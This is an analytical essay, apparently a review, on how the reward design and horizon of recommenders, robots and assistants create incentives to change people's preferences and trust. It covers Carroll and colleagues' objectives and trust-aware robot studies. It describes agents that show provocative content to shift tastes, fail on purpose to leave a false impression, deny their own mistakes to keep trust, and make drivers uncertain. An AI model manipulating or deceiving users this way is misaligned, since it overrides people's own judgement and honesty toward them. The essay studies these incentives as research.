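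The advantage of influence over a long horizon depends partly on the assumption that the person cannot change back. Suppose the effect of a provocative item wears off after $k$ steps, whatever the recommender shows in the meantime, and changing the person again gives another reward of −3. Each cycle then gives a total reward of $-3 + 2k$ over $k + 1$ steps, which beats ordinary items only if $k$ is greater than 4. If the effect lasts three steps, the average is 0.75 per step, compared with 1 for ordinary items, and no horizon is long enough to make influence worthwhile. So a long horizon favours changes that last or can be renewed with little loss of reward.

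Carroll and colleagues give an example of the second kind of change. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores the conspiracy theories −100 and doing nothing 10. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores them 100, but he returns to his old self whenever the system does nothing. Over two steps, influencing Bob gives a total reward of 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The theorem doesn't cover this case because Bob can change back, but influence still gives more reward over three or more steps, since each further item adds 100 and keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

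### Longer and shorter horizons

Some researchers have recommended short horizons for agents that deal with people. Others have found incentives to influence people even at a horizon of a single step, or suggested that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, and a horizon shorter than the time a kind of influence takes rules it out. For example, if it took three provocative items to change the person, a recommender trained on two-step runs could never change them.

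It also gives the agent more time to benefit from influencing the person. With three items needed, the provocative policy earns $-9 + 2(H-3)$, so the agent can change the person from the third step, but doing so increases its total reward only from $H = 16$.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon also lets the agent take later losses into account. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news, but the user then trusts the recommendations less and future rewards fall. Suppose, with invented scores, that a trusting user gives clickbait 2 points and news 1, while a disillusioned user gives news 0 and clickbait −1 and never regains trust. A recommender that considers only the next step shows clickbait first and then news, earning 2 points over ten steps. One that always looks two steps ahead finds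 that news followed by clickbait yields 3 points, while clickbait followed by news yields 2. It therefore shows news, repeats the comparison at each step, and earns 10 points.

If the recommender instead plans for a session of exactly ten steps, its best policy is to show news nine times and clickbait on the last step, because no later step depends on the user's trust. In Carroll and colleagues' version, too, a system that keeps replanning with a horizon of more than one step always chooses news, but one with a fixed end finishes on clickbait if the user still trusts it. A fixed end to the period over which rewards count therefore brings back the short-horizon problem for the final steps.

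According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a recommender to learn to make users addicted. They present this as a hypothetical case, and when they wrote, it was an open question whether actual recommenders learn such strategies. Still, the case shows why a designer choosing a horizon can't consider each kind of influence separately.

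There is also not always a single point at which influence starts or stops being worthwhile. In another of the paper's constructions, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the next, with the reward falling by one each step after that and eventually becoming negative.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
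|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive for influence at either and might wrongly assume that all the horizons between them were safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence alternates forever between being optimal and not being optimal as the horizon grows by one step at a time, though they expect such patterns to be rare in practice.

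A system's horizon can be hard to determine. A recommender might choose each item separately, with no planning, by picking the one with the highest predicted score. If that score is the length of the user's whole visit, as it was at YouTube in 2016, the prediction reflects everything that usually happens after the item, including any change in the user. Choosing items this way changes users' visits, and engineers then retrain the prediction model on the new data. Repeating these two steps amounts to policy iteration, a standard method for finding the policy with the best long-term return. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system's effective horizon is the longest one contained in the metrics it optimises. The argument requires accurate predictions and a stable environment, and real recommenders also filter and rearrange their results, so convergence to the best long-term policy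 may be far from complete. Even so, the lack of a planning algorithm is poor evidence that a system is short-sighted.

### What counts as doing nothing

All the definitions of influence refer to an inaction policy, but it is often unclear what that policy would be for a deployed system. A recommender has to put something on the page. If a chatbot stops replying to a distressed user, the user will notice, and in the model of Tsoi and colleagues, a robot can reduce trust by waiting.

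Studies of how social media algorithms amplify content face the same problem, and Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used. The most common is probably a feed in reverse chronological order, and others are a different recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about the same system. For example, someone may read more political news than they would without the platform but less than they would with a chronological feed.

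In the clickbait example, the choice of what counts as inaction determines which recommender has an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, would probably show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. With news as the baseline, the recommender with a one-step horizon has an influence incentive and the one that keeps looking two steps ahead has none. If clickbait were the default, the incentive would instead belong to the two-step recommender, which treats its users better, even though both recommenders would behave exactly as before.

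The comparison also leaves out anything an earlier version of the system did to the person, because it begins with their mental state at the start of the run. In the constructed recommender example, a person whom last year's version permanently changed can't be changed again, so this year's version would count as having no influence on them, whatever it showed.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, but argue that it is still useful for theoretical analysis. They say designers should be even more cautious about influence where the policy is especially hard to define. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open how to establish that a particular system has an influence incentive. Another weakness of the definition is that it counts any difference from the baseline, however small. Almost every system people use would influence them in this sense,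 so in practice one also needs to measure the size and direction of the change.

However, this objection doesn't affect an agent's reasons for changing people. The recommender compares $2H - 5$ with $H$, and neither value depends on which kind of content counts as inaction. The baseline determines only whether the recommender's choice counts as influence. It affects behaviour when a designer includes it in the objective, for example by penalising influence. If clickbait were the baseline, the penalty would give the agent a reason to keep showing it.

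## Robots and assistants built to shape trust

The idea of letting a robot plan around a person's trust goes back to *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018). Trust is the hidden state in its trust-POMDP, but the reward depends only on the task, unlike in the model of Tsoi and colleagues.

The task is to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The team earns 1 point when the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It earns nothing when the person steps in. The team loses no points if the robot drops a bottle, but it loses 4 for the can and 9 for the glass.

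To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues showed videos of the robot to 222 online participants, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, more sharply when it had been high. Participants usually let the robot handle bottles even when they trusted it little, but they often stopped it from taking the glass. A model of their choices that included trust fitted only slightly better than one that ignored it, partly because people differed so much.

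The resulting policy moves the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and began with the glass, testing 201 new participants online and 20 in person with a real arm. With the trust-POMDP, online participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. In-person participants stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Team scores were significantly higher in both experiments.

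However, average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes affected trust more, so a robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it finish. The trust-POMDP's advantage seems to have come from attempting the glass once trust had grown, rather than from producing more trust overall.

### Failing on purpose

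Both experiments used a robot that always succeeded. Chen and colleagues also describe a robot that fails on purpose to lower a person's trust, but they computed and simulated its behaviour without testing it with participants.

For this case they assumed the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try then has an expected score of $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$, compared with 0 if the person intervenes. They also allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. Under the best policy, the robot starts with the can to see whether the person intervenes. If the person does nothing, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails to pick up the bottles. By the time it reaches for the glass, the person is likely to stop it.

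Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points of reward. Ignoring discounting, this is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points, so the lower reward made deliberate failure much more attractive.

Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust to what the robot can do, but that description is only partly right. The person becomes rightly wary of letting the robot take the glass, but also gets the false impression that it can't lift a bottle. Because the model represents trust as a single number, the robot can't lower trust only in its handling of glasses. A spoken warning might have done that, but this arm couldn't speak.

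Over 10,000 simulated runs, the policy scored −1.36 on average, while a policy that maximised trust scored −1.65. The trust-maximising robot reached for the glass first. Trust is lowest at the start, so the person would probably step in before seeing the robot fail.

### Useful silence and useful distrust

An assistant can also influence people by withholding help. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model an assistant that decides at each step whether to give advice. The hidden state is the user's engagement, the probability that they follow the advice. The assistant earns reward only when the user decides correctly.

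Steyvers and Mayer assumed how a user's engagement changes rather than learning this from people, and tested the assistant only in simulation. In their model, each piece of advice that the user didn't need reduces engagement by 30%. When advice prevents a mistake, or the user makes one, engagement rises by 30% of the gap to full engagement. After five pieces of unneeded advice, a user who started fully engaged would follow only 17% of further advice.

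The simulated users always decided correctly in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. In a run of 100 steps that alternated between the two, the planning assistant stayed silent in familiar situations, and users made 91% of their decisions correctly. They got 85% right with advice at every step and 77% with none. When users were right only 70% or 80% of the time in familiar situations, constant advice was the best policy, so planning had no advantage.

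The assumed dynamics could also reward an assistant for staying silent when a disengaged user needs advice, because a mistake made without advice raises engagement. The results show little sign of this, since the best policy usually gave advice about half the time, which matches the share of unfamiliar situations. A larger problem is the assumption that the advice is always right. Following it can never cause a mistake in the model, so the assistant has no incentive to encourage users to doubt it, even if some of its advice would be wrong in real use.

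A task reward can favour high or low trust depending on what distrustful people do. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a human partner whether to wear heavy protective gear. The reward depends on the partner's health and on how long the search takes, while trust depends on whether the advice proves correct.

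In one version, distrustful people ignore the robot and use their own judgement. In the other, they do the opposite of what it recommends, which makes a distrustful partner as easy to steer as a trusting one. Failures also change trust faster than successes do, so a robot can gain by giving an undecided partner bad advice to make them distrustful.

With an accurate robot and trust starting at 0.33, average trust rose to 0.48 when distrustful people ignored the robot's advice and fell to 0.22 when they did the opposite. Adding a reward for gaining trust, mainly in the early rounds, raised final average trust in the second case from 0.22 to 0.35 but worsened the average mission score from −768 to −833. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports similar reverse psychology in a policy trained for team performance in a simulated cheating game. Real people may not reliably do the opposite of what they are advised,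 so these results mainly show what a task reward permits.

Guo, Shi and Yang also got a more reassuring result from their model. When they had the robot plan as though its partner's own information was correct, it placed a higher value on low trust, because the partner would do better without its advice.

### Rewarding the mental state itself

*Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality* (Zahedi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts a hidden state, the person's willingness to help, directly into the robot's reward. In the paper's online game, a person and a robot collect tokens separately, and occasionally one gets trapped in a room until the other comes to help. Zahedi and colleagues modeled willingness to help as having four levels and used the play of 540 people to estimate how it changes. Their algorithm alternates between inferring the hidden levels and adjusting the model's probabilities. The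 odds that people helped were about ten times as high with a robot that helped them.

With the main test's settings, the four levels earn the robot about 0, 3, 14 and 41 points per event. The robot loses 15 points when it helps, and also when it flashes a signal that it needs help. Moving someone from the third level to the fourth therefore makes up for that loss in a single event. The designers based the values on how many tokens people at each level tended to collect, but the robot is rewarded for the person's estimated willingness to help, not for tokens.

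In the test, 100 new participants each played nine rounds with a robot that used one of five strategies. People helped the planning robot 17 percentage points more often than a robot that never helped or signalled. The latter approximates the inaction policy reasonably well, so the difference is a fairly direct measure of influence on behaviour. But the planning robot didn't differ significantly from one that always helped and signalled, in either tokens collected or how often people helped. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being helpful, and planning may mainly save the robot some effort. The robot's estimate of people's willingness to help also rose faster under the planned policy, but that estimate came from the same model that chose its actions.

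BAIT, a controller for self-driving cars, treats a driver's uncertainty as something to produce. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a robot car that repeatedly merges in front of the same person. Drivers who learn that it always gives way may stop letting it in. BAIT estimates two hidden quantities, how far the driver expects the robot to yield and how much they currently favour progress over safety. Mun and colleagues specified by hand how these change. The controller rejects any movement whose estimated task cost, including the risk of a collision, exceeds a fixed limit. Among the remaining movements, it minimises a cost that depends on the driver's belief. In influence mode, this cost is

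$$C = 0.8\,(1-H)^2 + 0.2\,\phi^2,$$

where $\phi$ runs from 0 if the driver is sure the robot will push in to 1 if they are sure it will yield. $H$ is the driver's uncertainty, from 0 for certain to 1 for no idea. A driver who correctly expects the robot to push in gives a cost of 0.80, while one who has no idea gives 0.05. The robot is better off if the driver can't predict it. In trust mode the preference reverses, and the cost is lowest when the driver is sure the robot will yield.

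The planner plans only five seconds ahead, so it can't calculate how one merge will affect the next. The penalty based on the driver's belief stands in for those later effects. This is a practical reason to reward a mental state even when the designer ultimately cares about the task.

Thirty people drove in a simulator, with 20 merges against each of three versions of the controller. One stayed in trust mode, where the robot gave way, another stayed in influence mode, and the third switched to influence when too many merges failed or the driver seemed to expect it to yield. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for trust mode, 3 for the switching version and 2 for influence mode. Comfort was 5, 4 and 2. The switching version held drivers back about as well as constant influence did, so it improved on unpredictable driving.

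Mun and colleagues also argue from simulations that a predictable robot can't keep its influence, even if it is predictably assertive. But this result was almost inevitable, because they programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after being fairly sure for several steps, whatever they were sure of.

### Trust as a means and trust as the reward

Experiments with a delivery robot show how the choice of reward can change what an agent should do with the same person. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, asked people to send a robot with medicine to patients' rooms or steer it there themselves. They used data from 16 online participants to estimate how trust changed. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. A success earned 50 points, a failure lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. After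 each failure, the robot sent one of four messages.

Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates are enough to work out what a planner would choose, though they didn't build one. Sending the robot earns an average of $0.75 \times 50 - 0.25 \times 100 = 12.5$ points, which is less than steering it by hand. For simple deliveries, people with high trust always sent the robot, while people with low trust sent it about half the time and would average 21.1 points. The table applies this calculation to a person who trusted the robot before it failed. It also includes a hypothetical robot that succeeds 95% of the time, assuming people would respond to it in the same way.

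| Message after a failure | Trust stays high | Next score, 75% reliable robot | Next score, 95% reliable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 14.0 | 41.5 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 14.7 | 40.9 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 15.3 | 40.5 |

A robot rewarded for trust would deny the mistake at either level of reliability. One rewarded for the delivery score would apologise if it were 75% reliable, because people would do better to steer it themselves and an apology loses the most trust. Once its success rate passed about 87%, trust would raise the score, so this robot would also deny the mistake. Neither reward depends on whether the denial is true. Mangalindan and colleagues advise designers not to use denial to shift blame from a robot that is at fault, but a planner would follow that advice only if the designers built it into the objective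 or the available actions.

An agent with a task reward has a reason to correct mistaken trust when it leads to worse decisions. This is an advantage, since too much trust and too little can both lower the score. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) similarly measures miscalibrated trust by the reward lost because of it. But the agent has no reason to correct a false belief that leaves the score unchanged or improves it. The person's false belief that the robot can't lift bottles, for example, helps to save the glass. The agent also uses its own model to judge what helps the task, so if it overestimates its abilities, it will try to win more trust than it deserves.

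When the reward increases with trust itself, the robot loses even this limited reason for accuracy. A robot that fails half the time gets as much reward from a trusting user as a reliable one, and correcting the user would lower that reward. It may still perform well, because good performance is often the easiest way to gain trust. A designer could instead reward a close match between trust and the robot's actual reliability, but the robot would then need a good estimate of both.

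A combined reward can at least limit how much of the task an agent sacrifices for trust. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ at each step, where $\Phi$ can be a score for the person's trust. Over $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{n+1})-\Phi(s_n)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_{N+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

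Starting trust is fixed, so the bonus can change the policy only through final trust. The policy with the bonus loses at most as much task reward as it gains in expected final bonus. For example, if it raises the final trust score by 0.4 without discounting, it loses at most 0.4 task points. In the trust model, only the robot's performance changes trust, so a robot can't gain trust by making excuses. The delivery experiment suggests that real people's trust also depends on other things.

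### What short experiments leave out

The longest of these human studies lasted about an hour of deliveries or 60 merges, and the test of prosocial shaping lasted nine rounds. Experiments this short can show that people respond to a robot's actions, but a model fitted to their data may miss small effects that build up. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that high trust never falls after a successful delivery. If it in fact fell after 1% of successful deliveries, data from 16 people might not reveal it, but 87% of users who started with high trust would lose it at least once over 200 of them.

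Short tests can also miss an incentive to influence people that only appears later. In the earlier recommender example, where changing a person takes three provocative items, a nine-round test of an agent optimised for nine rounds would reveal no such incentive.

People also have more time outside the laboratory to work out what a robot is doing. The trust-POMDP assumes that they don't expect deliberate deception. Someone who finds out that the robot fails with bottles on purpose may stop treating its failures as evidence of what it can do, so the learned dynamics would no longer apply. In the BAIT study, it took drivers fewer than 20 merges to start taking increasing advantage of the robot that gave way. Over months, they might learn to handle the switching version too.

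The experiments also don't show how far a change in a person extends beyond their behaviour toward the robot. Zahedi and colleagues define prosociality as willingness to help both robots and other people, but their game recorded only whether people rescued the robot. They caution that they inferred the hidden state from behaviour and didn't verify people's motives. A person who returns a favour in a token game may have become more generous, or may only have learned that this robot returns favours.

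## Fixed and changing objectives, and whose evaluation counts

Tsoi and colleagues describe the reward in their robot model in two ways that seem to contradict each other. In their introduction, they say that including the person's mental state turns a predefined goal into a "dynamic objective" and lets the agent influence its own reward function. In the formal definition, they call the reward function "a fixed mapping known to the agent".

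The earlier recommender example shows how both descriptions can be true. The person scores ordinary and provocative items 1 and −3 before the change, and 0 and 2 after it. These scores form a fixed table with one row for each mental state. In the notation of Tsoi and colleagues, $R(e,p,a)$ is the whole table and $R_p(e,a)$ is the row for a given mental state $p$. The recommender can't alter the table, but it can change which row applies by changing the person. The same outcome then earns a different score, and in this sense the objective is dynamic.

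Even a fixed mapping can leave it unclear whose evaluation counts. If the satisfaction score treats trust as a quantity to raise, the designer's evaluation counts. But the score may instead stand for the person's own verdict on the result, which the agent can influence by changing the person. Someone then has to decide which version of the person should score each step.

### One reward function for each mental state

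The dynamic-reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues makes this choice explicit. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of mental states $\Theta$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ that covers changes in both the world and the person, and a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, one for each mental state. Each function can score any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different mental state. For example, the person's original reward function gives ten provocative items −30 points, even though the person would have changed by the time they saw the second one. The model doesn't specify which function should score a given step.

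Carroll and colleagues define $R_\theta$ as the reward function that the best available learning method would infer from a person in mental state $\theta$. Reward functions defined this way clearly change, since few people would give the same answers 80 years apart. They also assume that the designer knows all of these functions and how the person moves between them. This assumption is generous, but it strengthens the argument, because any remaining difficulty can't be due to missing data about the person.

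A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it has the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every mental state the person could reach:

$$\nexists\, \pi:\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

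The recommender example is ambiguous because the best policy for the original person shows ordinary items throughout, while the best policy for the changed person shows provocative items from the first step. If both versions of the person favoured the same policy, the choice would be obvious, even if they gave it different scores.

### Putting the person into the state

The mental state is part of the world from the agent's side, so a designer could add it to the state, writing $\dot s_t = (s_t,\theta_t)$, and use a single reward function $R(\dot s_t,a_t,\dot s_{t+1})$ instead of the formalism above. Carroll and colleagues object that this either adopts one particular objective without argument or leaves the objective unspecified.

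The new function has two mental states among its inputs, the one before the step and the one after, and they may disagree. The recommender's first provocative item gets −3 from the person who sees it and 2 from the person they become. The most natural reading is that the mental state at the start of the step decides, so that

$$r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

But this is the real-time reward, which makes influence worthwhile in the recommender example at six or more steps. A designer can instead leave open how the two mental states should count. The larger state then describes the situation correctly, but the agent has no objective yet. If the satisfaction score of Tsoi and colleagues is the person's own verdict, they make the first choice by using a fixed mapping.

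That choice needs an argument, because real-time reward can favour a policy that no version of the person wants. Carroll and colleagues point out this problem, and an example with invented scores shows how it arises. A person gives item A 1 point and item B none. Seeing B once permanently makes them more generous, so they then give A 10 points and B 5. Both the original and the changed person would choose A at every step. Over ten steps, always showing A earns 10 points in real time, but showing B once and then A earns 90, so an agent maximising real-time reward would show B first to make the person more generous.

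One can also expand the state to support any other objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring complete runs, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. Their MDP stores the entire history in the state, gives no reward until the last step, and then gives the score for the whole run. So one can always rewrite a changing reward as a fixed one once someone has chosen whose evaluation counts, but the rewriting doesn't help to make that choice.

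### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score for step $t$ under mental state $\theta$. For each objective, the agent maximises the expected value of the expression shown.

| Objective | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ |
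| Natural shifts | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, R_\theta(t)$ |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that don't influence the person |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, separately at each step |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen mental state $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | No single sum (a condition on policies) |

There is a case for each of these objectives. With real-time reward, each moment is evaluated by the person as they are at that moment. Final reward uses hindsight, on the grounds that people's judgement generally improves with time. It resembles the usual form of RLHF for language models, in which people compare finished responses. Initial reward ignores all later changes in the person, so the agent seems to have nothing to gain from causing them. Fitting a reward model once and then training against it is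 similar. These comparisons with real systems are loose, and they depend on several simplifying assumptions made by Carroll and colleagues.

Natural-shifts reward allows for the changes that would have happened without the agent by using, at each step, the mental states the person would probably have been in under the inaction policy. Constrained real-time reward forbids the agent from altering the course of the person's mental state at all. The myopic objective keeps the agent from considering the future, so it can't plan to benefit from changes in the person. Privileged reward suits a designer who believes that evaluations should come from one particular mental state, such as a fully informed one.

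ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total when $R_\theta$ scores the whole run. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some version of the person and at least as good for the rest. Influence is allowed, provided that everyone the person might become approves of the result.

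The next table applies the objectives to the recommender over ten steps, treating ordinary items as inaction.

| Objective | Always ordinary | Always provocative | Optimal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 10 | 15 | Provocative |
| Final | 10 | 20 | Provocative |
| Initial | 10 | −30 | Ordinary |
| Natural shifts | 10 | −30 | Ordinary |
| Constrained real-time | 10 | Forbidden | Ordinary |
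| Myopic (first step) | 1 | −3 | Ordinary |
| Privileged: original person | 10 | −30 | Ordinary |
| Privileged: changed person | 0 | 20 | Provocative |
| ParetoUD: original, changed person | 10, 0 | −30, 20 | Ordinary |

Final reward gives the agent the strongest reason to change the person. Even with a single step, a provocative item scores 2 points and an ordinary one scores 1, because this objective counts the person's approval afterwards and not the −3 they gave the item while watching. ParetoUD rules out even one provocative item, since each one lowers the original person's total by 4 points.

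### The poet, and the person who can't change their mind

Initial reward can also give the agent a reason to change someone, even though it looks safe in the table. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

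With initial reward, the assistant turns Derek into a poet and keeps him one, because the ambitious Derek scores every step. The Derek who has to live that life gives each step −10. The agent changes him because the outcome he originally wanted also makes him someone who doesn't want it. His new mental state doesn't itself earn the agent any reward. Lowering the unhappy Derek's scores can make the real-time result arbitrarily bad without changing the optimal policy.

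Several other objectives that protected the recommender's user also turn Derek into a poet, including natural-shifts reward and the myopic objective. Natural-shifts reward does so because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Real-time reward, which performed badly in the recommender example, leaves him alone, as do constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. The optimal policy for final reward keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he gives the final evaluation.

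The assistant may not wrong Derek at the start, since he said he would accept unhappiness. Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. Most people who plan to go swimming tomorrow want to swim only if they still feel like it. Derek's ambition may not be conditional in this way, and Alice's request that her assistant refuse any later order for unhealthy food isn't. But the reward functions in a dynamic-reward MDP can't express this difference directly. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ scores what happens in the world, not the mental state of the person it happens to, so it can't include a condition like "poetry, as long as I still want it". Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a closely related limitation and suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one mental state to another.

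Optimizing the reward function a person starts with can also keep that person from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose a designer learns Bob's reward function after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist. The optimal policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his old views, the system would ignore his new wishes and influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again. Relearning his reward function every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

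Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in a cooking game, where a person and a robot put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. The person enjoys a task more the more they do it. In one case, a person who starts out caring only about the team's score and deliveries wanders to the far side of the kitchen and could easily carry an onion back. Doing so would raise the score, but it would also give them a taste for handling onions and draw them away from deliveries, so a robot maximising initial reward would block their way to the onions. A robot maximising real-time reward would instead block the plates to shift the person's taste towards onions. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a person who enjoys handling onions gets more enjoyment per soup.

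A policy that is optimal under ParetoUD can still harm someone. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can get him to drink two by making him so worried about dehydration that he aims for three. He still falls one unit short and is now anxious as well, so his score for his own situation drops from −1 to −5. ParetoUD nevertheless counts this policy as optimal, because he would rather drink two units than one whatever he aims for. The anxiety comes with the higher aim, so it lowers the scores that the version of him that aims for three gives to both policies equally, and doesn't affect the comparison. ParetoUD compares policies by what each version of the man wants to happen in the world and doesn't consider which version it would be better to be.

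### A tutor with the same numbers

The recommender's scores could equally describe a violin tutor, with hours of video games in place of ordinary items and lessons in place of provocative ones. The pupil dislikes the first lesson, but it changes their tastes, and from then on they prefer lessons to games. This change is implausibly fast, but no faster than in the original example.

Every number in the second table stays the same. Real-time and final reward lead to lessons, while most of the other objectives leave the pupil playing games. But many people who were glad to see the recommender stopped would want the tutor to continue, so they would favour the objectives they had rejected for the recommender.

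Carroll and colleagues make the same argument by pairing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She gives the nudge −100 when tired and 100 once it has energised her, the same scores Bob gives conspiracy theories. If an agent should respect the wishes of the energised Diana and of the Bob who hasn't yet met the conspiracy theories, then no general objective does the right thing in both cases. Diana's case is less clear than the violin tutor's, since she may have every right to be left on her couch, and Carroll and colleagues mark the nudge as hard to assess. But the argument only requires that the two cases could deserve different answers.

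The model leaves out facts that arguably matter, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that exercise improves Diana's health. Designers should include such facts where possible, but someone would still have to decide that truth and health matter and that a pupil's boredom in the first lesson doesn't. Carroll and colleagues add that designers can hardly hope to elicit every relevant consideration for a system as open-ended as a social media feed, which influences its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics.

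### Attempts to find a single standard

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in people's circumstances. In their account, someone who comes to love classical music has developed, by listening, a capacity to get more out of it, while their underlying taste has stayed the same. This fits the violin pupil well. The pupil has always valued enjoyment, and the unpleasant first lesson helps build the ability to enjoy later ones, so adding up the scores as they occur is the right way to judge the result.

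But the same account fits the recommender's user, since the first provocative item might have built up a capacity to enjoy outrage. Treating tastes as stable means representing the change in the state instead of in $\theta$, and it also means adopting real-time reward. It does not distinguish a capacity worth having from one the person would be better off without.

The idea works better when the change is in a person's circumstances or beliefs. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and refuses a second hasn't changed their view of breakfast. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call such a case, or a change in someone's factual beliefs, a change of reward function. A designer could model the person's beliefs separately and score each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. If Alice's assistant had persuaded her that fast food was harmless, it would then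 get no reward for her satisfaction, and so none for deceiving her. But the designer would be choosing to count the informed Alice's evaluation over the actual Alice's, and the method doesn't help if she knows the risks and has stopped caring about them.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true reward function beneath their moods and mistakes, and argue that designers couldn't find it if it existed. Inferring it from people's biased and inconsistent answers requires a correct model of the biases, and earlier work showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal both a person's biases and their goals. The alternative is to ask the person in an ideal condition, but Roderick Firth, the philosopher who proposed such an ideal observer in 1952, thought it would have to be omniscient. These are good reasons to expect measured preferences to keep changing, but they don't show that all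 measured preferences are equally good evidence. A designer might reasonably trust what someone says after a night's sleep more than what they say in a rage, without claiming to have found their true reward function.

Someone might also defend real-time reward by arguing that, if the scores are correct, Bob gains more from his later enjoyment than he loses at the start, so perhaps he should become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes points awarded by different versions of a person are comparable. In the recommender example, suppose a point from the changed person is worth only half a point from the original one. The provocative policy then earns $-3 + (H-1) = H-4$, which is less than $H$ at every horizon, so the incentive to use it disappears. Initial reward and ParetoUD never compare points across versions, so rescaling one version's scores wouldn't affect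 them.

The two versions of the person also cannot settle the matter by reporting stronger feelings. If the original person multiplied their objection to the first provocative item by the number of steps, the provocative policy would earn $-3H + 2(H-1)$, which is always less than $H$. But the changed person could respond by raising their score from 2 to 10, which would make provocative items the better policy again at any horizon of two steps or more. Carroll and colleagues compare this escalation to strategic voting and note that it never ends.

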